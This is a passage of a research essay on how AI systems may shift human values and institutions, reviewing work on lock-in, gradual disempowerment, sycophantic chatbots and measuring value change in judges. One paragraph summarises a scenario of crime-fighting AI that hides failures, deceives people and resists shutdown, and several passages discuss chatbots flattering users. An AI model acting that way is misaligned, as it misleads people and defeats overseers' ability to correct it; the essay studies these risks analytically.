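With κ = 0.01 and the earlier settings, circumstances change at about 0.00083 a step without assistants and 0.00019 with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Users who change slowly also slow the institutions that would otherwise have pressed them to change. The users' lag is then only about 0.08. A researcher comparing people's values with their institutions would find them close together and might conclude that the assistants had done little, even though both values and institutions were changing more slowly.

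The paper also warns of "normative mode collapse", in which groups with different circumstances end up with the same average values. But the proof assumes that circumstances stay constant. Under that assumption, the assistants' pull disappears, and the convergence comes entirely from people influencing one another. AI causes the convergence only in an extension where a developer gives every assistant the same fixed values. That version is closer to the 200-person experiment, in which three different chatbots moved people in the same direction.

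### How a population can count its own opinion twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, hypothesise that the feedback loop between people and a shared AI model will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each takes imperfect measurements and combines them using Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to more precise information. The people tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these and reports back.

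People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If someone tells the AI that a jar probably holds 300 sweets and it answers "about 300", she becomes surer without having learned anything new. When she then expresses that greater confidence to the AI, its answers spread it to everyone else.

Let a be the AI's trust in each person and b each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if:

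number of people × a × b > 1

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.15, the product is 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25. The weight of old evidence is then multiplied by 2.25 each time it passes to the AI and back, while each new measurement counts once, so the earliest errors eventually dominate. With both kinds of trust at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old evidence loses weight with each pass and the group finds the truth.

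The condition may be harder to meet than a popular chatbot's millions of users would suggest, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, a would be 1 divided by the number of people and the product would equal b, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also sets no minimum size for the final error, so a group could settle permanently on an answer that is only slightly wrong.

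The unknown number in Qiu and colleagues' proof has a correct value, but there may be no correct way to weigh liberty against safety. They suggest that on questions without an objective truth, a population might instead converge on harmful beliefs, such as racism. False confidence could work the same way on those questions, but the proof does not cover them.

They then simulated the loop in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small LLM, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same LLM played an authority that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg,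 the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

This result is weak evidence about people, because the participants were copies of one LLM that were instructed to consult an authority and received no outside evidence. If the authority had averaged their opinions, the participants should have ended up near the middle, so their move to the extremes may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises a debate.

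### The WildChat test

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Most of their tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

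They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages by picking pairs at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both. "Baptism" and "confirmation" might share a small branch on Christian rites, while "baptism" and "income tax" might share only the whole tree. The score is:

diversity = 1 − log(average of (tree size / shared branch size)) / log(tree size)

The score ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000, the ratio would be 1,000 and the score would be 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

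If the loop exists, a new model version trained on more recent human data should repeat users' own ideas back to them and reduce diversity further. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the website switched model versions. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend at a switch suggests that the new version contributed.

On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches the researchers could study, but the other measures were less consistent. At the last switch, from one version of GPT-3.5 to another, only one of the five other measures showed a statistically significant downward bend, and one pointed upwards. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who those users were, all six estimates were negative but only two were significant. Over the year, diversity in value-related concepts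 fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues describe these findings as early-stage evidence that partially supports their hypothesis. Even that may overstate the evidence, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If it answers some questions better or refuses others, people will change what they ask it, whether or not it has learned from earlier users. The loop requires new versions to absorb opinions that older versions influenced, and the test didn't establish that this had happened.

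A narrower range of concepts does not mean a narrower range of values. Scientists who study fewer topics may still care about as many things as before. People who stop asking a chatbot about religion may still pray, and two people who ask about the same law may want opposite outcomes.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even a lasting change in values need not threaten humanity's survival or potential. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes in institutions could grow large enough to do so. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Ideas need people to spread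 them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

AI could remove this dependence by doing the work more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and people without wages would have less influence as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can act more independently of their populations.

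In culture, AI systems could come to write, select and pass on ideas, so an idea could flourish without benefiting any human community. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it online, the text entered later models' training data, and models from other companies could then produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because LLMs reproduce it easily.

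This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as firms and governments follow their own incentives. A loss of influence in one area could also cause losses in others. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with payments to citizens, it would restore their incomes but gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose, permanently, the ability to direct resources or influence outcomes. They count this as an existential catastrophe even if people remain comfortable.

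The evidence is weakest for the claim that the loss would become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so the figures they cite do not yet show the decline they fear. Their historical examples show that harm can spread between systems, but not that it becomes permanent. Tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public attitudes for decades, but governments later taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising and banned smoking in many public places.

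Critics can reply that people still have votes, courts and property, and will use them before losing them. Law and publicity have already curbed some uses of software, including RealPage's. Competition can help too, since a company whose customers want a human doctor or an honest chatbot has a reason to provide one.

Kulveit and colleagues respond that customers can demand human service only while they have money to spend. They also argue that restricting AI means giving up some of its benefits, so companies have an incentive to evade restrictions, and countries that impose them may fall behind countries that don't. They therefore expect most such limits to be stopgaps, and think the limits' success depends on international coordination.

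The disagreement is largely about timing. Correctives work if people use them before losing their influence, and correction can be slow, as it was with ICE's risk tool. Public backlash also depends on people objecting, and they may see nothing wrong if their values have shifted along with their institutions. Value distortions could therefore weaken the defences against disempowerment, but this remains a conjecture.

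### Accumulating damage

Disempowerment could leave the economy running smoothly without human control, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path that ends in breakdown. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. She contrasts this with the "decisive" catastrophe of most earlier writing, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity.

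Her illustration is set in 2035. Convincing fake videos have made it hard to know what is true, and criminals use AI to break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and stop trusting public institutions. Automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

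Social norms matter in this scenario before the power fails. People who expect others to lie or to report them will cooperate less in an emergency, even if everyone still values honesty and liberty. The earlier steps extend trends that researchers have documented, but only the scenario itself supports the final step, from a terrible crisis to a collapse without recovery.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This shows that trouble can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, and international connections also spread vaccines.

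A stronger objection is that societies repair themselves between shocks. Suppose each scandal lowers trust in public institutions by five points and reforms win back four. After fifty scandals, trust would have fallen by fifty points. If the reforms win back all five, no damage accumulates. Some correctives work this way. For example, stock exchanges now pause trading after steep falls because regulators learned the danger from earlier crashes. The hypothesis therefore holds only if AI causes damage faster than law, competition and public pressure can repair it, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate either rate.

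She accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and proposes computer simulations to provide it. She also sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive kind of catastrophe. That may be true, but both could still be unlikely.

### AI as a risk factor

A more modest claim is that current AI makes other catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one, though it may not be an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity itself but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

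Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen examine how AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. Governments that believe they are in a race to develop AI may cooperate less and neglect safety, whether or not their rivals are really dangerous. If officials give more weight to speed and less to caution, their value weights have changed, possibly with consequences far beyond their own country. Large technology companies can pressure governments that try to regulate them. AI surveillance gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

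An invented example shows how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that could end civilisation, and a 10% chance that the world's response to it would fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If AI-generated falsehoods make people distrust health agencies and so raise the chance of failure to 12%, the risk becomes 0.12%, which is a fifth higher in relative terms but an absolute increase of only 1 in 5,000.

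Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen have good evidence that surveillance has spread and that governments worry about falling behind. They have much less evidence on how much these trends raise the chance of catastrophe, and often argue only that a link is conceivable. The concept of a risk factor is also very broad, since almost anything that makes cooperation harder could count, including a recession or a badly run election.

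AI may also reduce the same risks, for instance by helping scientists detect a new disease. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recognise that it could do a lot of good, but they do not try to estimate the net effect. So even if they are right about the ways AI adds to existential risk, they have not shown that the total risk has risen.

Law has had some success against powerful companies. In 2021 Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, but the two sides eventually reached an agreement. A race between states is harder to correct, because no government can impose its laws on a rival and each fears slowing down alone. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else.

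## What the cases share, and why two research agendas overlook them

Law, competition and publicity can correct a shift in values only if someone notices it. The table compares the six cases on whether the shift gets noticed, and on how good the evidence is that values changed and not just prices, behaviour or output.

| Case | Value at stake | Mechanism | Who gains | Who noticed | Evidence that values changed | Whose job it was to look |
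|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in courts and immigration detention | Liberty | Scores draw attention to risk; ICE removed the option to recommend release | Officials who fear blame for a release | Lawyers and journalists, in ICE's case | Participants in an online experiment weighed risk more heavily; none for officials | Courts and the agencies themselves |
| Rent software | Independent pricing, keeping homes occupied | Software uses rivals' data and puts revenue before occupancy | Landlords and RealPage | Some property managers, then renters and prosecutors | None; rents probably rose | Competition authorities, but only for the pricing |
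| AI tools in science | The importance of a question | Tools make some questions cheaper to answer | Scientists who adopt the tools | Researchers who study science | None; topics shifted | Nobody in particular |
| Ranked feeds | Civility, honest argument | Ranking favours posts that attract reactions | Platforms, and parties good at emotional messages | Parties and Facebook's own staff | Some parties' accounts of their conduct; readers' policy priorities moved on X | Platforms |
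| Agreeable chatbots | Making amends | Training on approval encourages agreement | Developers, and users who want comfort | Researchers, but few users | None for the norm; users were less willing to apologise than after criticism | Developers |
| Value judgments with chatbots | Concern for others, the user's own judgment | Conversation changes priorities, or users ask for verdicts | Nobody obvious | Researchers, but few users | A brief shift in reported values | Developers |

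### Small effects, no claimant and no malfunction

For most of the people affected, the effect was small, though detention is an exception. Renters paid somewhat more, and people who talked to a chatbot rated personal success slightly higher for a short time. Small effects are hard to trace to a cause. Suppose 1,000 people in a town owe a friend an apology each year, and 900 of them used to give one. After chatbots become popular, only 850 do. Of the 150 friends who hear nothing, 100 would have heard nothing anyway, and none of the 150 can tell from her own case whether she is one of those 100.

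A change in values also seldom has a victim who can complain about it. In several cases, people complained about some other harm they suffered alongside it. A renter can sue over the extra rent, for example, but not over a change in her landlord's view of price-fixing.

Most of the systems had not malfunctioned either. Facebook's formula slowed the fall in comments, as the company had hoped, and AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, so an engineer checking either for faults would have found nothing relevant. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because OpenAI has treated it as a defect but ordinary training on people's preferences can produce it.

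### Deliberate and unintended changes

The cases differ most in whether anyone intended the change. ICE's management chose to stop its tool from recommending release. RealPage allegedly designed its software to accept more empty flats in return for more revenue. But nobody decided that scientists should favour questions with plentiful data, or that people should come away from a quarrel more convinced that they were right.

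Intent can also change over time. Facebook did not set out to make Polish parties more negative, but once its own researchers had reported the parties' complaints, any decision to keep the formula meant knowingly accepting that side effect. Chatbot developers are now in a similar position with sycophancy, since at least one publishes figures on it.

A deliberate change is easier to study because researchers can trace it to a decision made on a particular date, as Hausman could with ICE's edit. An unintended, gradual change has to be measured against a baseline that probably nobody recorded. Someone is also responsible for a deliberate change, and can defend it as policy or lose a challenge to it in court. No one could have sued over the drift in scientists' topics, and it is unclear who would have defended it.

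### What the near-term agenda looks for

Research on the near-term agenda usually starts with a person or group that a system has wronged, and asks who is accountable. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out this approach for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The group develops methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and investigates issues such as algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. These methods suit the ICE case well, because the regulations entitled many detainees to an individual decision. They are less useful for the norm of repair, because nobody has a legal right to live among people who apologise.

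Tests for bias have a similar limit. Suppose a risk score makes judges more cautious, so that they detain 45% of defendants in every ethnic group instead of 40%. An audit that compares the groups will find no difference between them before or after the score is introduced. Even when a change in how people weigh risk also widens the racial gap, as in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, auditors would record the disparity without learning of the change.

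Publicity also influences the agenda. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues that near-term research tends to react to problems once they are apparent. Its examples are racial bias in parole algorithms and breaches of patient data, which became prominent after widely reported mistakes. Slow changes in norms rarely produce a single incident for newspapers to report.

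### What the long-term agenda looks for

Researchers on the long-term agenda prioritize the most severe harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite a statement by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, that it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. They also cite a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a stated "focus on extreme risks". Somewhat ruder arguments on Facebook do not meet this standard unless they lead to something much worse. The argument about gradual disempowerment is an exception, because it connects ordinary changes in institutions to a permanent loss of human influence.

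Loi and colleagues suspect that researchers in this tradition underestimate dangers that work through several institutions. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracies fail to cooperate and so cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but accept that establishing the bias would take empirical research. There is also a good reason to discount long chains, since if each of three steps has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is under 3%. Researchers are mistaken only if they discount such chains by more than this, which Loi and colleagues do not show.

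They also complain that research on existential risk takes attention and money from immediate problems, including emotional manipulation by chatbots. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. The figure doesn't show whether any of that money would otherwise have gone to the problems they care about.

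Another limit, Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is that alignment researchers typically treat alignment as a property of a single system, and so can miss harm that arises when well-behaved systems interact with people and institutions. He cites a study of predictive policing in which software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the software sends still more officers. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

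Großmann also describes "performative target shift", in which an AI system changes the values by which people later judge it. Suppose users find 60% of a chatbot's answers to moral questions acceptable in its first year. If talking to it gradually changes their views, they may find 75% of the same answers acceptable two years later. The developer would record an improvement in alignment, although only the users had changed.

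One objection is that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann answers that in a complex society nobody can reliably predict which small changes will grow into catastrophes. That may be true, but it applies equally to thousands of other small changes, so it gives safety researchers no particular reason to study values first.

### What a survey of long-term effects found about values

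Some researchers concerned with the long term have considered values directly. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed five areas in which AI could have very lasting effects: science, cooperation, power, values, and the ways people produce and judge information. They looked for effects on many future generations, perhaps a century or more from now. An effect that would have happened soon anyway might not count, because it could "wash out". For example, if Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterward.

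Their discussion of values is mostly about who or what controls the future. They argue that competition has often overridden what people wanted. For example, Japan largely eliminated firearms for over two centuries but readopted them after 1853 to resist Western colonisation, even though this went against the values of its elite. AI might help people cooperate and escape such pressures, or reason better about morality, but it might also take control away from them.

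One of Clarke and Whittlestone's scenarios comes close to value capture. A society hands law enforcement to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. As the systems grow more capable, they suppress complaints and hide failures, so reported crime keeps falling whatever happens to actual crime. Eventually they deceive people on a large scale and resist attempts to shut them down. Clarke and Whittlestone treat this as a loss of control to AI. The survey does not discuss the possibility that police chiefs could come to regard reported crime as the thing that matters, even without deceptive software.

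The other areas only partly overlap with the six cases. The discussion of science covers how much AI could speed up discovery and whether it would speed up dangerous fields, but not which questions scientists might stop asking. The discussion of information mentions recommendation algorithms and polarization. Clarke and Whittlestone call the long-term effects they survey "under-explored" and say, in particular, that there is little analysis of how long the effects on power and inequality would last.

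### Effects that fall between the labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone explain more generally how such effects are overlooked. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four dimensions in practice, but writers use each label as if it described one thing. The last column of this table applies the dimensions to a hypothetical change in which a simple risk score permanently increases the weight judges give to risk.

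| Dimension | Near-term label | Long-term label | Judges permanently weigh risk more heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI | Much more advanced AI | Current AI |
| Impacts | Immediate | Far in the future | Immediate, and for decades afterwards |
| Certainty | Well understood | Speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | Any scale | Very large scale | Serious, but far from catastrophic |

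The example fits neither label. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention similar ones, such as current algorithms that make inequality irreversible, or data-hungry applications that change norms about privacy. They say that most of their own work is on the medium- and long-term effects of fairly current AI, and that others have neglected this area. They didn't count papers to check whether it is neglected, and many researchers think their own subject deserves more attention.

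They suggest that certainty and extremity reflect people's motives. Some researchers want problems they can document, and others want the problems with the highest stakes. A possible change in judges' values appeals to neither group, which may explain its neglect better than confusion over timing does.

The four dimensions also fail to distinguish harm to a person from harm to an institution. If the judges' weights returned to normal after a year, the change would be near-term in both its technology and its effects. A researcher looking for a wronged defendant could still miss it, because the change was to a standard the judges shared. For the same reason, studying effects over the next 5 to 15 years, as the Trust & Technology Initiative proposes, would only partly help. ICE edited its tool in 2017 and Facebook changed its formula in 2018, so timing does not explain why those cases were overlooked.

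### How separate the two camps are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division between the camps. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had an LLM discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They gave each paper a score:

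safety score = safety keywords matched / all safety and ethics keywords matched

A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. This may be an underestimate, because a paper that matches just one keyword can't be scored as mixed.

They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of all collaborations were within one camp, compared with 73.5% of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher. These percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which matches the overall figure (491 of 591 is 83.1%). If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the collaborations would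 have been within one camp, so researchers did prefer co-authors from their own camp.

But the sum has no separate category for mixed authors, who made up 51% of the people in this network. Roytburg and Miller must either have left them out of this figure or assigned each of them to one camp. Either choice hides some of the people who connect the two camps.

Their most striking claim is weaker. In the abstract, they report that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people would connect the two groups however the network was divided, so the concentration is poor evidence of a split between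 safety and ethics.

The distances between authors are also less clear than the headline suggests. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels had been random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly harder to reach from one another than from safety authors.

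How often two groups write together does not show whether they have missed a topic, since even groups that never do so may study the same problem. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and not necessarily a lack of shared ideas. Their published keywords include "political polarization" and "attention economy", but none on pricing, competition or sycophancy. They also left out journals, so they missed the articles in *Science* on sycophancy and in *Nature* on AI's effect on research topics.

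Bringing the camps together might not fill the gap either. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that checks both whether a model resists jailbreaking (attempts to get around its safety rules) and whether it treats groups fairly. A chatbot could pass both parts and still tell every user who describes a quarrel, whatever their group, that the other person was at fault.

### Systemic risks in the EU's code of practice

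Official lists of risks also indicate what gets attention. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes a way to fulfil them. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter concerns the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the people who led the drafting.

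CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks from their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the types to consider as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, and mentions harm to democratic processes as one example.

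Four of the six cases fall largely outside the chapter. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits it to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". Pretrial risk formulas, RealPage's software, feed-ranking systems and AlphaFold2 are not general-purpose models. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require very large platforms to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, so ranked feeds are at least partly on an official list.

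The two chatbot cases could qualify, because the chapter covers the kind of model that runs the leading chatbots. It is debatable whether sycophancy is harmful manipulation, since manipulation usually implies an aim, and a model can learn to agree with people without its developer or anyone else aiming to change what they value. A provider could instead treat weaker social norms as a risk to societal well-being. But providers draw up their own lists of risks, and they must describe how each risk could come about in the real world. With so little evidence that chatbots have weakened any norm, a provider could reasonably defend leaving this risk out.

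Critics disputed the scope of the list throughout the drafting. *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft by Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, objected that remote and speculative risks were over-represented. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, complained that a later draft had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the law, under which a systemic risk has to result from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commissioner responsible for technology, argued that a model's size and reach can also create systemic risks.

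The dispute over reach matters a great deal for value distortions because flattery requires no advanced capability. A flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might change what people expect of each other, but a far more capable one with a thousand users could not.

### Research outside both agendas

Many people have studied these matters, so it may seem odd to call them overlooked. Competition lawyers have pursued RealPage for years, media researchers study ranked feeds, and sociologists documented what rankings did to law schools. Some AI ethics research also covers these matters, arguably including Green and Chen's experiment. Among AI companies, Anthropic supplied 1.5 million conversations for a search for distorted judgments, and researchers at Google DeepMind modelled assistants that hold their users to old values.

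The two camps are partly stereotypes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe many groups that belong to neither, such as regulators, security professionals and open-source developers. They also find common ground between the camps, including a concern that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later. An account of what researchers in each agenda look for can only describe what is typical, and many researchers work on other things.

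Researchers have therefore not neglected these subjects, but the narrower question of whether anyone's values changed has been more neglected. People in each field mostly studied what they usually study. Economists estimated rents, lawyers looked for coordination between landlords, and researchers who study science counted papers and citations. There appear to be no before-and-after surveys of property managers' or scientists' values. The studies that asked people about values or moral judgments are recent and small, such as the chatbot experiments with 200 and 53 participants.

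The split between AI ethics and AI safety probably doesn't explain even this narrower gap, because competition lawyers and economists, who are mostly not involved in that dispute, left the question out too. A simpler explanation is that values are hard to measure and most fields can manage without measuring them. A court can order landlords to stop using each other's data without knowing what the landlords believe. But ethics researchers ask whose values a system serves, and safety researchers try to align AI with human values, so both need to know whether the systems they study are changing those values.

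## How to identify and measure a value distortion

Imagine a county that plans to give its judges a pretrial risk score, and wants to know whether the score will change how they weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of release. Researchers could work through seven steps:

1. Name the value at stake and its source.
2. Choose the unit to study: persons, a norm or an institution.
3. Fix a baseline.
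4. Find a comparison that lacks the AI system.
5. Measure the value or its weight.
6. Test whether the change lasts and spreads.
7. Judge whether the change is a distortion.

The county is invented, and so are all the numbers in the worked examples below.

### Naming the value and choosing the unit

Researchers should take the value from a source other than their own opinions, such as a statute, a professional code or a survey of the people affected. For the county's judges, the value of liberty comes from their legal duty to impose the least restrictive conditions. No law requires people to apologise to their friends, so a study of chatbots and apologies would have to take its value from a survey.

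Researchers should name the value they are testing before they see any data. Schwartz's questionnaire covers 19 values. If a chatbot changed none of them and researchers ran an independent test of each at the usual 5% level, they would still have about a 62% chance of finding at least one apparent change. A published result about a value that the study plan doesn't mention is therefore a warning sign.

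The same behavior can also fit different values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need a situation in which they predict different choices, such as a decision that no colleague or relative will hear about.

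The choice of unit determines whom to measure, and a change in one unit, such as an institution, doesn't prove a change in another, such as its members. Suppose five of the county's ten judges detain 20% of defendants and the other five detain 40%, for an average of 30%. If two lenient judges retire and two strict ones replace them, the average rises to 34%, although no judge has become stricter. Researchers can detect this by calculating the rate separately for judges who served throughout. If only the court's overall rate has moved, the institution has changed without a change in how its continuing judges decide.

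### Fixing the baseline

One measurement before the court adopts the score is not enough, because the detention rate may already have been changing. Suppose detention rose from 30% to 32% to 34% in the three years before the score and then reached 38%. A before-and-after comparison would show an increase of four percentage points, but if the earlier trend would have continued to 36%, the score accounts for only two of them.

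If the supposed effect starts before the system does, either something else caused it or people reacted to the announcement. ICE's officers in New York were already refusing more releases in the months before the agency edited its tool. So the county should start recording before it announces its plans.

Real cases also change from year to year, so the county could ask its judges to decide a fixed set of 40 written cases and store the answers. New judges, or the same judges years later, could then decide the same cases.

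Most researchers arrive too late for this and must rely on archives such as old decisions, minutes and training manuals. New software often changes what people write down as well as what they decide. If the recorded reasons become longer and more uniform in the week a court adopts a new form, the form is a more likely cause than a change in how the court decides.

### Finding a comparison

Random assignment gives the clearest comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a general framework for experiments in which an algorithm advises and a human makes the final decision, and applies it to a pretrial risk score. The county could show the score in a random half of cases. But a judge who learns from scored cases to think more about risk may do the same in unscored cases, which would make the comparison understate the effect. A steady rise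 in detention in the unscored cases would suggest this was happening.

If the county can't randomise, it could use staggered adoption, where some courts get the score a year or two before others. Courts that volunteer first may be stricter or better funded, or may face rising crime. If their detention rates were already diverging from the other courts' before anyone had the score, the comparison is unreliable.

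A third option is to compare decisions just before and just after a software change, as Hausman did with ICE's tool. This fails if something else that affects decisions happened on the same day. To check for that, researchers can look at decisions that the software could not have affected. If detention also jumps in a court that doesn't use the score, a new law or a notorious crime may be responsible.

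### When everyone shares one environment

As with ranked feeds, all these comparisons mislead if the system also affects people who don't use it. Suppose the score leads the judges who see it to detain ten percentage points more defendants. Colleagues who don't see it notice that the court has become stricter and detain six points more. An experiment comparing the two groups will measure an effect of four points. If the colleagues also detain ten points more, it will measure no effect, even though the whole court has become stricter.

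Norms make this problem worse because they are shared expectations. A researcher can give half the judges a score, but can't give half of them a norm without changing what the other half expects. As the norm spreads, the difference between the groups shrinks.

A better design assigns whole courts to three groups, in which none, half, or all of the judges see the score. Researchers could then compare judges who don't see the score in the half-and-half courts with judges in the courts where no one sees it. Any difference measures how far the change has spread.

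This works only if the courts are reasonably separate. Newspapers, appeal courts and professional conferences connect them, and a popular chatbot or social media platform reaches almost every town at once. Researchers can then compare places by how much people use the system or when it arrived, but heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. If a system reaches everyone at the same time, researchers may be able to show that a norm changed but not why.

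### Measuring a value weight

To measure the weight of risk against hardship, researchers can model how a judge's decisions depend on each. Let R be the risk that the judge perceives and H the hardship that detention would cause the defendant, both on a scale from 0 to 4. Before the county introduces the score, the judges' decisions fit this equation:

log-odds of detention = −2 + 1.0 × R − 1.0 × H

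Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. Zero means a 50% chance, and negative numbers mean less than that. For a defendant with R = 2 and H = 1, the log-odds are −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, a 27% chance of detention. After a year with the score, the equation has become:

log-odds of detention = −2 + 1.5 × R − 1.0 × H

The same defendant now has log-odds of −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, a 50% chance of detention. Offsetting one point of risk now takes one and a half points of hardship instead of one.

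The rise from 27% to 50% doesn't establish this by itself, because the judges might have become more severe with everyone. Moving the constant from −2 to −1 would also give this defendant a 50% chance of detention. But the explanations predict different results for other defendants. The table shows the chance of detention when H is 1.

| Perceived risk | Before the score | More weight on risk | More severe with everyone |
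|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 95% | 88% |

Defendants who seem to pose no risk are no worse off if judges give more weight to risk, but are more than twice as likely to go to jail if judges have become more severe in general.

The score might also have raised the judges' estimate of this defendant's risk from 2 to 3. With the old weights, that gives −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, or 50% again. Researchers can rule this out only by measuring perceived risk separately, as Green and Chen did.

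Researchers should also compare the ratio of the two weights, not just the weight on risk. If judges merely applied their old standard more consistently, both weights and the constant might double, giving −4 + 2R − 2H, but one point of hardship would still offset one point of risk.

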